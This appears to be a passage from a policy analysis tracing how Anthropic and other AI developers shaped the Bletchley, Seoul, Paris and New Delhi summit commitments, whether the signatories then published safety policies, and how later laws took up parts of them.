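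Distinctive details are better evidence of where officials found their material. Anthropic's numbered safety levels, its most distinctive contribution, appear in neither the British chapter on capability scaling nor the Seoul commitments. But in the British paper, officials recommended testing models for "autonomous replication and adaptation", ARC Evals' term for a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new challenges. Anthropic had called its version "autonomous replication", so officials probably took the term directly from ARC Evals or from someone who worked with the team.

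People can easily credit Anthropic with ARC Evals' work because both used the same name for their policies. Oliver Habryka, quoted in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, complained that people were confusing the ideal policy ARC Evals had in mind with the one real example, Anthropic's. He worried about people overrating Anthropic's policy, but the same confusion can also lead them to overrate the company's influence.

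Anthropic has a better claim to have influenced what the commitments required of other firms. In its reply to the British government, it said it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, expressed the same hope the week before Bletchley in City AM's *Anthropic founder calls for a ‘race to the top’ in AI safety*. By the Seoul summit, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the 16 signatories had published such policies, so the other 13 were promising something new. That promise is the closest match between a safety-focused company's request and a summit text, but ARC Evals had asked for the same thing.

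### The same researchers

Christiano and ARC Evals were working with the British government before Anthropic published its policy. The UK government's taskforce issued its first progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), on 7 September 2023. A summary by techUK, a British technology trade association, titled *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, lists Christiano as a member of the taskforce's advisory board and ARC Evals as one of its first partners. Officials could therefore have learned about the idea from the people who devised it.

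Other researchers were also telling officials what frontier companies should do. In 2023 GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, surveyed experts from industry, academia and civil society. It found a high level of agreement on measures to manage risk, and shared the results widely with policymakers in Britain and the EU. The British government says it drew on companies, academics, research institutes and civil society when it prepared its October paper. Because so many people recommended similar measures, it is hard to tell where any one recommendation came from.

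ARC Evals and Anthropic were not entirely separate influences, though. They had worked together on Anthropic's tests for autonomous capabilities, Christiano and Anthropic's founders had all worked at OpenAI, and Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president. The researchers might have had less success if no company had been willing to adopt their idea.

Anthropic's main contribution was probably a working policy. Once it existed, ministers could call capability scaling an emerging practice, and other companies could hardly claim that no business could accept it. But officials also included practices that only academics and civil society groups had proposed, so they did not need a company to go first. OpenAI was also preparing a policy, and ARC Evals had been consulting several parties. The idea would probably have reached the British paper without Anthropic, perhaps in a weaker form. It is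 less certain that 13 other companies would have accepted it by May 2024 without a competitor's example.

### Traces of the other companies

The pro-innovation language in these texts can't be credited to one group of companies. It would have suited Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Mistral. The British paper has a section headed "Pro-Innovation approach", and officials wrote that safety measures must not stifle innovation. But the government had used such language for years. Ritchie and colleagues recount that Oliver Dowden, then technology secretary, described British digital regulation as "pro-innovation" in July 2021, before most frontier developers were well known. In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, ministers also claimed the support of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for their approach.

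The Seoul commitments are also flexible. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times, and the companies reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained why in public. Any signatory could have wanted this flexibility. Anthropic had described its own policy as an early version that would need rapid correction, so it would have benefited as much as Amazon.

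The treatment of open models is more likely to show whose ideas were adopted, because the companies had opposing interests. Meta and Mistral released open models, while Anthropic and OpenAI kept their best ones under their own control. In the October paper, British officials warned that developers can't recall an open model and that users may be able to remove its safeguards. They advised companies to begin with small or reversible releases, but said the benefits of open models for researchers might sometimes outweigh the risks. The chair's summary of a Bletchley discussion also covers both risks and benefits.

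None of this appears in the Seoul commitments, which don't mention open models. Companies promise to protect "unreleased" model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so the promise doesn't cover weights they choose to publish. This wording suited Meta and Mistral, and the hosts wanted both to sign.

The phrase about unreleased weights came from the White House commitments of July 2023, which Meta had agreed to but Mistral had not. If Meta obtained the wording as a concession, it probably did so in Washington, months before either summit. Officials may have dropped the warning about irreversible release because Meta or Mistral objected, or just to cut a long paper to a page or two. Open-model developers could also accept the general promise not to deploy a model above their thresholds, since they would set the thresholds themselves.

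### What the safety-focused companies did not get

At Bletchley, Amodei called responsible scaling policies a prototype for regulation. He hoped that governments would take the best parts of each company's policy and build "testing and auditing regimes with accountability and oversight", rather than copy Anthropic's policy directly into law. The Seoul commitments extended the voluntary approach to more companies, without an auditor or any penalty for companies that broke them. Under the last paragraph, companies should explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to assess their models and check their compliance, so a company could comply by explaining that it involved no outsiders.

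The signatories also agreed to less detailed commitments than Anthropic had accepted for itself. Anthropic had stated which attackers its security should stop, and had applied its deployment rules to its own staff as well as to customers. The Seoul commitments include "robust security controls" but don't specifically mention a company's internal use of its models. A developer could keep a dangerous model for its own researchers and argue that the model had not been deployed, although the commitment on development might still apply.

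OpenAI had stressed research on aligning superintelligence in its reply to the British government. The Seoul signatories promised to prioritise research on "societal risks", again using the language of the White House commitments, but did not promise to work on alignment. Google DeepMind's wishes are harder to compare with the result because it published its framework only days before the summit, when the commitments were probably close to final.

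Amodei also co-wrote a proposal for governments that was only partly successful. In October 2023, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) called for an international body of experts on AI safety. Its seven authors included Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. At Bletchley, the governments instead backed a report on the science of frontier AI (UK government, *“State of the Science” Report*, 2023), and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it.

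This report gave governments a shared account of the evidence, which was part of what the authors wanted, but it fell short of a permanent panel. Even this partial success is little evidence of influence by safety-focused companies, because Inflection was not known for safety and most of the authors did not run an AI company. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, chaired the Bletchley discussion on international cooperation.

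Anthropic expressed no disappointment about any of this in public. Its *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023), published three days after Bletchley, welcomed the declaration and the scientific report. The company called the British institute's testing the most technically sophisticated work it had done with any government. It also repeated its hope that its scaling policy would guide other developers and regulators, though "not as an alternative to regulation". Anthropic had good reason to praise its host if it wanted further invitations, so this account is a poor guide to what it requested in private and failed to get.

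## Whether the other firms did what they had signed

When 16 companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, 13 of them had no frontier safety policy and promised to write one. If Anthropic and the other safety-focused developers shaped the substance of the commitments, these 13 should have changed their conduct after signing. If a company broke its promise, that is good evidence that nobody influenced it much. Keeping the promise is weaker evidence of these developers' influence, because the company may have been responding to the British government, a new law or its own customers.

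### Who published a safety policy

The companies had promised to publish their policies before the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Seven of the 13 have published one: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. Magic and Nvidia, which signed later, have also published theirs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 policies, these nine plus those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

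The timing suggests that the deadline mattered. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list that seems to follow the order of publication, has only Magic and Naver between Google DeepMind and Meta. Meta published in February 2025, and G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI come after it on the list. METR had counted all six by March. Few companies had therefore followed Anthropic's example in 17 months, and then six published within weeks of a date agreed at a summit. Magic is an exception, as it appears to have published before it signed.

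Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the other eight signatories have not kept the promise. Six of these are Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese companies (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). The other two are IBM, which only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

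The total then stopped rising. METR counted 12 policies in both March and December 2025. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Zhipu still had no policy in early June 2026. It doesn't grade the other six, so METR's December count is the latest complete one.

Inflection's failure matters less because it had stopped competing at the frontier before it signed. Mistral has less excuse, because it still develops general-purpose models and had also joined the Bletchley testing statement. IBM and Samsung had ample resources to write a policy, so size did not guarantee compliance.

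In China, the idea spread mainly through organisations that had not signed at Seoul. Zhang and colleagues report that 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a separate set of national commitments in December 2024, promising safety assessments before release and continued testing afterwards. In July 2025, the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which had attended Bletchley, published the closest Chinese equivalent to a frontier safety policy. It proposed "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks, but it was a model for developers to adopt and did not commit any company to following it.

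### What the later policies contain

A company could meet the deadline with a vague document, so METR checked which elements each policy included as of December 2025. The table shows four of these elements. The last column refers to tests designed to find everything a model can do, so that the company does not underestimate the model.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | Tests of full capability |
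|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | No |
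| Cohere | No | No | No | No |

Among the later companies, only Meta, Microsoft and G42 included all four elements, as the first three had. Amazon and xAI left out the conditions for halting development, although this was the firmest part of what they had signed. Cohere's policy has none of the four and deals largely with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Its chief executive had welcomed a move towards such concerns at Seoul, so the company seems to have signed the commitments without changing its view of which risks matter.

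A "yes" in the table shows that an element exists, not that it is good. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI set numerical thresholds but did not say who decides what happens when a model crosses one, and a reviewer called them "effectively non-binding". Meta has not disclosed performance thresholds for chemical and biological risks.

Even so, Meta is the best example of a rival whose conduct changed. In December 2025 its policy covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In April 2026 it added loss of control, a risk that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had long emphasised. Meta also had Apollo Research test its Muse Spark model for deception, and it completed its outside tests before using the model widely inside the company, whereas OpenAI completed outside tests of GPT-5.5 only after wide internal use. But the Future of Life Institute notes that several companies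 expanded their policies as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU, so those deadlines may have influenced Meta more than Anthropic's example did.

Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, reported that 60 British lawmakers had signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind had released the model in March 2025 without key safety information, although signatories at Seoul had promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. The campaign group PauseAI published the letter and may have chosen Google DeepMind partly because a company with a reputation for safety is easier to embarrass.

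### Scores on the White House commitments

The commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 provide a second check on whether larger firms, or firms with a reputation for safety, comply more. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations, and gave a point for each indicator that the company had published enough evidence of meeting by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

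OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (both 66.7%). The average score was 53.3%. Apple scored lowest at 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

A company's size did not predict its score well. Apple and Nvidia were among the most valuable companies in the world, and Nvidia scored 50%. A reputation for safety was a better predictor, since the top three companies are the ones usually credited with it. But each indicator is worth 3.3 points, so Google scored only one indicator higher than Microsoft, and Anthropic only two higher. Gaps this small mean little because the scorers initially disagreed so much.

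The clearest divide was between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and the other companies. The forum's six members had the six highest scores and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Similarly, among the Seoul signatories, all six members published a safety policy, but only six of the other 14 did.

Membership may have helped companies comply, because the forum publishes technical guidance on safety frameworks. It also raised their scores directly, because Wang and colleagues awarded one indicator largely on the basis of membership, but that explains only a small part of the gap. The members develop frontier models or have large policy teams, and most do both, so they might have scored well without the forum.

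Anthropic and Inflection were similar in size in 2023, and both were among the first seven signatories, but Inflection scored only 36.7% for keeping its commitments, far below Anthropic. This fits the idea that a company founded on safety takes such promises more seriously. However, Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft by the time it was scored, which may also explain the gap.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company that did the work without publishing anything got no credit. Some firms also scored points for watermarking audio or images when they had no models that produced either. Most importantly, the scores don't measure what companies would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report this themselves, because public documents rarely reveal it.

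### Early access to models

Governments wanted to test new models before companies released them, and the safety-focused developers were the first to offer this. DailyAI's *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic* (2023) reports that Sunak said in June 2023 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access". *Safety first?*, by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also lists Microsoft among the companies that had committed to pre-release access by the time of the Bletchley summit.

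According to the AI Safety Newsletter, a 2024 Politico investigation found that only Google DeepMind had let Britain's AI Safety Institute test a model before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful language model available to the public, without letting the institute test it first. Jack Clark of Anthropic called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

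On this measure, Anthropic did no better than Meta in the months after Bletchley. But Politico relied on unnamed sources, and neither the companies nor the government had published the exact terms of their agreement. The companies may have thought they had promised to cooperate in general terms, while Sunak told the public that governments would test models before release.

Anthropic and OpenAI made firmer arrangements in August 2024, when they signed testing agreements with the US government's AI safety institute. Wang and colleagues credited only these two firms with sharing non-public information with a government. The institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind,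 Microsoft and xAI have also signed agreements, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Neither announcement includes Meta or Amazon.

By mid-2026, Google DeepMind had lost its early lead. The Future of Life Institute records that British officials tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 before release, and that both British and American officials tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It lists only private testers for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. It found no details of outside testing for xAI's Grok 4.1, and Zhipu told the institute it had commissioned none. Some government testing is confidential, so this record may be incomplete.

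A reputation for safety therefore came to matter more for early access than for publishing a policy, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI. It is less clear that the two companies were being generous. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) described them as building cosier relationships with the testing bodies while developers were backing away from their other promises. The later American agreements also owe more to the US government's interest in national security than to a British statement from 2023.

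### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. That commitment had distinguished the original policy, and the companies at Seoul had accepted a version of it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now commits only to considering a pause, depending on what its competitors are doing.

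Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. If one developer stops while the others continue, it loses its position and the world is hardly any safer. The argument is serious, and ARC Evals had allowed for it in 2023, but only as an exception for emergencies.

The argument also shows that Anthropic thought the Seoul commitments had achieved little. Most of its main competitors had made a similar promise there. If Anthropic had trusted them to keep their promises, it would have had much less to fear from keeping its own.

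METR's policy director saw the change as further evidence that "society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks from AI. The director also worried that, without clear thresholds, danger could increase gradually without any single step seeming alarming enough to stop. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

That reviewer may have given Anthropic too much of the blame. OpenAI's revised policy of April 2025 already allowed it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. The reviewers also found that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in its earlier policies and that Meta had weakened its own. So the three companies best known for safety retreated along with Meta, which is hard to explain as a race to the top. If each developer may relax its safeguards whenever a rival does,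 the least careful company has the most influence over the rest.

Whether these changes break the Seoul commitments is debatable. The text lets companies revise their approach and choose their own thresholds, but considering a pause is weaker than promising to stop.

Anthropic kept the rest of its policy. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers still judged it the most detailed of the policies they graded, with a named officer responsible for it and outside reviews of the company's risk reports. In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development if well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stopped on the same verifiable terms. This position is consistent with Anthropic's stated reason for the change, but it makes a pause depend on an agreement that did not exist.

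### From voluntary promises to law

While companies were weakening their own policies, governments were making parts of them compulsory. The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company can show that it complies with the AI Act by following the code. Signatories must write a safety framework with measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

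California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines can reach $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which has nearly identical wording, takes effect a year later, with fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual outside audits from 2028, which the Seoul commitments did not require.

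These rules can apply to companies that resisted voluntary promises. Meta declined to sign the EU code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but California's law presumably covers both. Mistral has signed the EU code, but as of June 2026 it still had not published the framework it promised at Seoul.

But legislators have not restored the promise to pause. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the state cannot enforce a promise that the developer has removed from it. Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, which covers harms such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, close to California's definition of catastrophic risk. Its Responsible Scaling Policy deals with more extreme dangers, and Anthropic remains free to change its voluntary promises about those.

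Zhang and colleagues say that companies' safety policies informed the rules in the EU, California and New York. The Seoul commitments probably helped, because the number of published policies rose from three to 12 within a year, and legislators could then require something that most leading developers already had. But when the Seoul summit met, California's legislature was already considering SB 1047, which would have required written safety protocols, and the EU had already negotiated its AI Act. Anthropic also says it lobbied directly for SB 53 and the EU code. The summits made these duties easier for companies to accept, but legislators might well have imposed them anyway.

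## What changed in Paris and New Delhi

By February 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had far more capable models and far more revenue than at the time of Bletchley. Either change could have given them more say in Paris and New Delhi than at the first two summits. But the new hosts, Emmanuel Macron and Narendra Modi, wanted investment, successful domestic companies and wider use of AI, which were different priorities from Rishi Sunak's.

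### What the Paris statement left out

Shortly before governments met in Paris in February 2025, nearly 100 experts published the scientific report that Britain had commissioned at Bletchley. As Anthropic pointed out, the report covered both catastrophic misuse and loss of control. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) does not mention either of these risks, or frontier models.

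The Paris statement mentions safety mostly as one item in a list. The governments wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made. The one risk they promised to keep addressing was the threat to "information integrity", roughly the spread of false or misleading material. Most of the text deals with access to AI in poorer countries, energy use and the effects on work. Nine countries, including France, India and Kenya, also launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest.

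The largest technology companies seem unlikely to have shaped this text either. The governments said they wanted to avoid "market concentration", which Microsoft and Google would hardly have requested. They also chose to focus on open models, which suited Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face. British officials had been much more wary of open models in 2023. Hugging Face is the only AI company among the endorsers. The others are governments, international bodies, research institutes and associations. None of the ten industry participants in the Bletchley testing statement endorsed the text, though the organisers may not have asked them.

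Britain joined the United States in declining to endorse the statement. A government spokesperson raised an objection close to Anthropic's, saying the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

Donald Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, so the change of host since Seoul may not be the only reason the statement left out severe risks. But the United States refused to sign, so France did not win American support by leaving them out. The omission looks more like a French choice, although French officials may have softened the wording early on in the hope of winning that support.

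### What France wanted from its guests

Euronews (2025) reported that France made clear it was open for business, and contrasted this with the attention to harms at the two earlier summits. On the eve of the summit, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France, much of it for data centres. The largest backers included the United Arab Emirates and Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager. France therefore did not depend on Google or Microsoft for the money, let alone Anthropic.

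Macron also urged television viewers to download Le Chat, Mistral's chatbot, instead of ChatGPT. The host's aims would lead us to expect a bigger role for Mistral, such as this personal recommendation from the president, which neither the company's models nor its size can explain. But the recommendation doesn't prove that Mistral affected the statement. The focus on open models suited the company, but French officials had their own reasons for wanting an alternative to American systems.

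Campaigners who worry about AI's present harms were no happier with Paris than they had been with Bletchley. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp, the two directors of AlgorithmWatch, credited the summit with making AI's sustainability a subject of international politics, but complained about Big Tech's billion-dollar promises and partying.

### Anthropic's complaint

Dario Amodei called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement that began by thanking the French government. He named three topics that he said should top the next summit's agenda.

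Amodei wanted democracies to keep the lead in AI, which would require closer attention to the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment. He wanted governments to address severe security risks by enforcing transparency about companies' safety plans and helping to measure the dangers with outside evaluators. He also raised economic disruption. He thought AI systems might be comparable to a new country of highly intelligent people by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would be by 2030.

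Anthropic had as much reason to praise France as it had to praise Britain after Bletchley, so its public complaint is fairly convincing evidence that it did not get what it wanted. The Future of Life Institute, which builds no models, was just as unhappy. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, reports that the institute urged countries not to sign the statement and that many civil society groups that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley were extremely disappointed.

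Not every developer shared these concerns. MLex reported that Sara Hooker, then vice president of research at Cohere, said in Paris that her company concentrated on privacy, security, data and "multilingual impact". She said other companies were more interested in long-term risks that were "maybe more sci fi". Hooker doubted that voluntary commitments would lead to much action, but she saw some value in the reporting system for the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 code of conduct for developers, because every company answered some of the same questions.

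### The New Delhi Declaration

A year later, governments went further in the same direction. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that the New Delhi Declaration does not mention frontier AI, unlike the declarations from Bletchley and Seoul. IAPS also found that most of the language was aspirational and came from earlier UN resolutions. *From Safety to Impact* (Ranjan, Bhandari and Bhatt, 2026) also describes a decisive shift in the summits' purpose.

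DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a consultancy's summary, mentions that negotiators renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons", which suggests that somebody objected to the word "safety". The new name was apparently the Trusted AI Commons, which The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) describes as a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices for secure and reliable AI. Much of the content may therefore have survived. DGA Group does not say who wanted the change. The United States is an obvious candidate, since the Trump administration had already removed "safety" from the name of its own AI testing institute, but this is a guess.

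The American position left little room for a stronger text. In New Delhi, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Perrigo, 2026, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, Time). He also encouraged other countries to build their AI systems with American technology. India wanted closer relations with Washington. During the summit, it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips and critical minerals, and the two countries promised each other regulation that favours innovation.

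India also obtained the American endorsement that France had failed to get. The United States would hardly have endorsed a declaration that called for international limits on dangerous models. In New Delhi, unlike in Paris, the host's aims are difficult to separate from those of the United States.

Anton Leicht, who wrote the commentary on Anthropic's conflicting roles, gave Perrigo a broader reason for the lack of progress. Companies develop frontier models almost entirely in the United States and, to a small extent, China, so most countries at a summit have little power to make anyone coordinate. If he is right, even a developer that persuaded the host would have achieved little.

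### What the executives asked for in New Delhi

At the summit, Sam Altman suggested an international body for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, an idea that OpenAI had first proposed in 2023. Neither main text from the summit created such a body, even though OpenAI was one of the most capable and valuable AI companies in the world. Altman also said that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought artificial general intelligence could arrive within five years, but the declaration does not reflect this urgency.

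These companies may have got less partly because they asked for less. Perrigo described the executives as "in dealmaking mode" and said their speeches were largely about India's potential. Amodei suggested that advanced AI might make India's economy grow by 25% a year, though he admitted the number might sound absurd. He, Altman and Hassabis also spoke to a hall that was more than half empty because the organisers had restricted entry at short notice.

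These accounts fit Mark Brakel's complaint that the official outcome left out the risks people had discussed in the corridors. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* also calls the event more of a trade show than a policy conference. It was published by Brookings, a think tank with less of a stake in the outcome than Brakel's Future of Life Institute.

### The two company commitments

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, announced the New Delhi commitments on 19 February 2026. They consist of two voluntary promises:

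- **Usage data:** Companies will develop better measures of how AI is spreading through the world economy. They will publish anonymised, aggregated findings by the next summit, to help governments make policy on jobs, skills and economic change.
- **Multilingual evaluation:** Companies will improve how they test AI systems in different languages, cultures and real-world uses, especially in the Global South.

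Companies are expected to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima reporting system. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the New Delhi commitments contain no risk thresholds and no conditions for stopping development.

Cyrus Hodes, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, a group that held safety events alongside the summit, welcomed the commitments but said they "do not yet address the hard questions" (New Kerala, *Industry Leaders Chart Frontier AI Safety Path at Delhi Summit*). Stuart Russell was a little more positive, telling AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that he hoped governments would build binding law on them (Free Malaysia Today, *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI*, 2026).

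### Who signed

Accounts differ on who signed. The highest count is 13, but The Asia Group names 11: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. Telecomlive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* leaves out Amazon and Cohere.

Vaishnaw's speech does not settle the matter because he named only the Indian developers and referred to the others as leading frontier companies. He then called 12 leaders to the stage by their first names, according to the automatic transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026). That transcript is a poor substitute for an official list because it contains errors such as "Bharat Jain" for BharatGen.

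Neither list of company names includes xAI or a Chinese developer. One or two names are unaccounted for, so xAI or a Chinese developer could still have signed, but the omissions fit what reporters saw at the summit. Firstpost included xAI among the most striking absences. Perrigo described China as "all but absent" and noted that the summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year. China sent a vice minister and endorsed the declaration, but its delegation was smaller than in Paris.

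Zhipu had signed at Seoul, where the hosts were keen to advertise a Chinese signature. India regards China as a strategic rival and had less reason to want one. Zhipu's models had improved since Seoul, so their capability can't explain the difference. The holiday might explain why an executive didn't attend, but it is unlikely to explain why Zhipu didn't sign a document that companies could have approved from home.

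The four Indian signatories also reflect the choice of host, as the Korean signatories did at Seoul. None of the Indian firms was close to the frontier. Sarvam AI used the summit to launch a model with 105 billion parameters that works in 22 Indian languages, the kind of national achievement that Modi wanted to display. Mistral is missing from both lists, although its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, gave a keynote. He argued that governments and public institutions should not rely on foreign AI providers that could cut off their access.

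### Did the usage pledge come from Anthropic?

The promise to publish usage data is the most plausible sign of Anthropic's influence in New Delhi. In his statement on Paris, Amodei had announced the Anthropic Economic Index, which the company released that week. It tracks what kinds of work people use Claude for, and whether Claude helps them with a task or does it for them. Amodei called such monitoring a first step and asked governments to use their greater resources to do similar measurements.

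The table compares Amodei's three requests for the next summit with what happened there.

| Anthropic's request, February 2025 | Outcome in New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Democracies keep the lead in AI, with more attention to the supply of chips | China endorsed the declaration; India joined Pax Silica in a separate agreement |
| Governments enforce transparency about safety plans and help to measure severe risks | The declaration does not mention frontier AI, and the company commitments do not cover severe risks |
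| Governments measure the economic effects of AI | Companies promise to publish anonymised usage data |

Pax Silica matches part of the first request, but it was an American government project whose aims included semiconductor supply chains from the start. Anthropic more plausibly influenced the outcome of the third request, although companies did the work instead of governments.

Anthropic was early in publishing such data, but two other signatories had also done so by the time of the summit. In July 2025, Microsoft researchers released a study that linked 200,000 anonymised conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot to tasks in different occupations. In September, OpenAI and the Harvard economist David Deming published *How People Use ChatGPT*, which sorted messages by purpose and separated work from personal use. Any of the three companies could therefore have suggested a pledge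 that it was already close to meeting.

The wording doesn't point clearly to Anthropic either. Anthropic's index is distinctive because it separates helping people from replacing them, and the published summaries of the pledge don't draw this distinction. They refer to the "diffusion" of AI across the global economy. Microsoft had been studying adoption country by country, and Asia Society's *AI for All* cites its finding that use was growing almost twice as fast in the Global North as in the Global South. That finding suited India's argument for the summit well. But economists often use the word "diffusion", so it is only weak evidence of Microsoft's influence.

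Governments had also thought of something similar before Anthropic released its index. In the Paris statement, they supported a network of "Observatories" to study AI's effects on jobs. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a copy circulated on 7 February, presents the text as ready for adoption, with a small change to the title. Anthropic published its index the following week, too late to have inspired that clause. India co-chaired the Paris summit (Business Standard, 2025), so Indian officials knew about the proposal when they began to plan their own summit.

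Comparing firms' requests with summit results can easily mislead, as the second commitment shows. At the Paris summit, Hooker praised the Hiroshima reporting system and said Cohere cared about multilingual impact. A year later, Cohere signed a text that promised multilingual evaluation and suggested the Hiroshima system for reporting on it. Judged only by the match between requests and results, Cohere did better than Anthropic. But Cohere is much smaller, and India had its own reasons to want AI that works in Indian languages.

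Anthropic had an interest in the second commitment too. The Decoder's *At New Delhi summit, India pushes for a global AI commons* describes Anthropic's focus on Indian languages, and the company was already working with the Indian organisations Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI on locally relevant tests of its models.

It isn't clear who wrote the commitments. Perrigo says the Indian government announced them, and Nolan adds that the companies endorsed them. This suggests that officials controlled the process, but they may have started with ideas from the companies or asked what each would accept. Anthropic probably helped make it normal for developers to publish usage data, which made the pledge easier for India to obtain, but there is no evidence that the pledge depended on Anthropic. Even if it did, Anthropic would have succeeded on economic monitoring, while the summit ignored its request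 on severe risks.

### Investment and India's bargaining power

The Indian government was much more successful in attracting money. Vaishnaw said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and advanced technology over two years, and later totals for infrastructure alone exceeded $250 billion. The table shows some of the main announcements, mostly as The Asia Group recorded them.

| Company | Announcement around the summit | Among the 11 named signatories |
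|---|---|---|
| Reliance and Jio | $110 billion over seven years | No |
| Adani Group | $100 billion for data centres by 2035 | No |
| Microsoft | $50 billion across the Global South by 2030; AI training for 20 million Indian workers | Yes |
| Google | $15 billion data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam; two $30 million programmes | Yes |
| OpenAI | First customer of a Tata data-centre business, starting at 100 megawatts | Yes |
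| Anthropic | Office in Bengaluru; partnership with the IT company Infosys | Yes |
| Cohere | Open models covering more than 70 languages | Yes |
| Sarvam AI | Two language models and several other products | Yes |

Microsoft and Google had made their main pledges before the summit and repeated them there. The pledges also cover different periods, so adding up the figures would be misleading. Still, most of the money evidently came from Indian conglomerates. Reliance and Adani do not develop frontier models, so their absence from the commitments is unsurprising.

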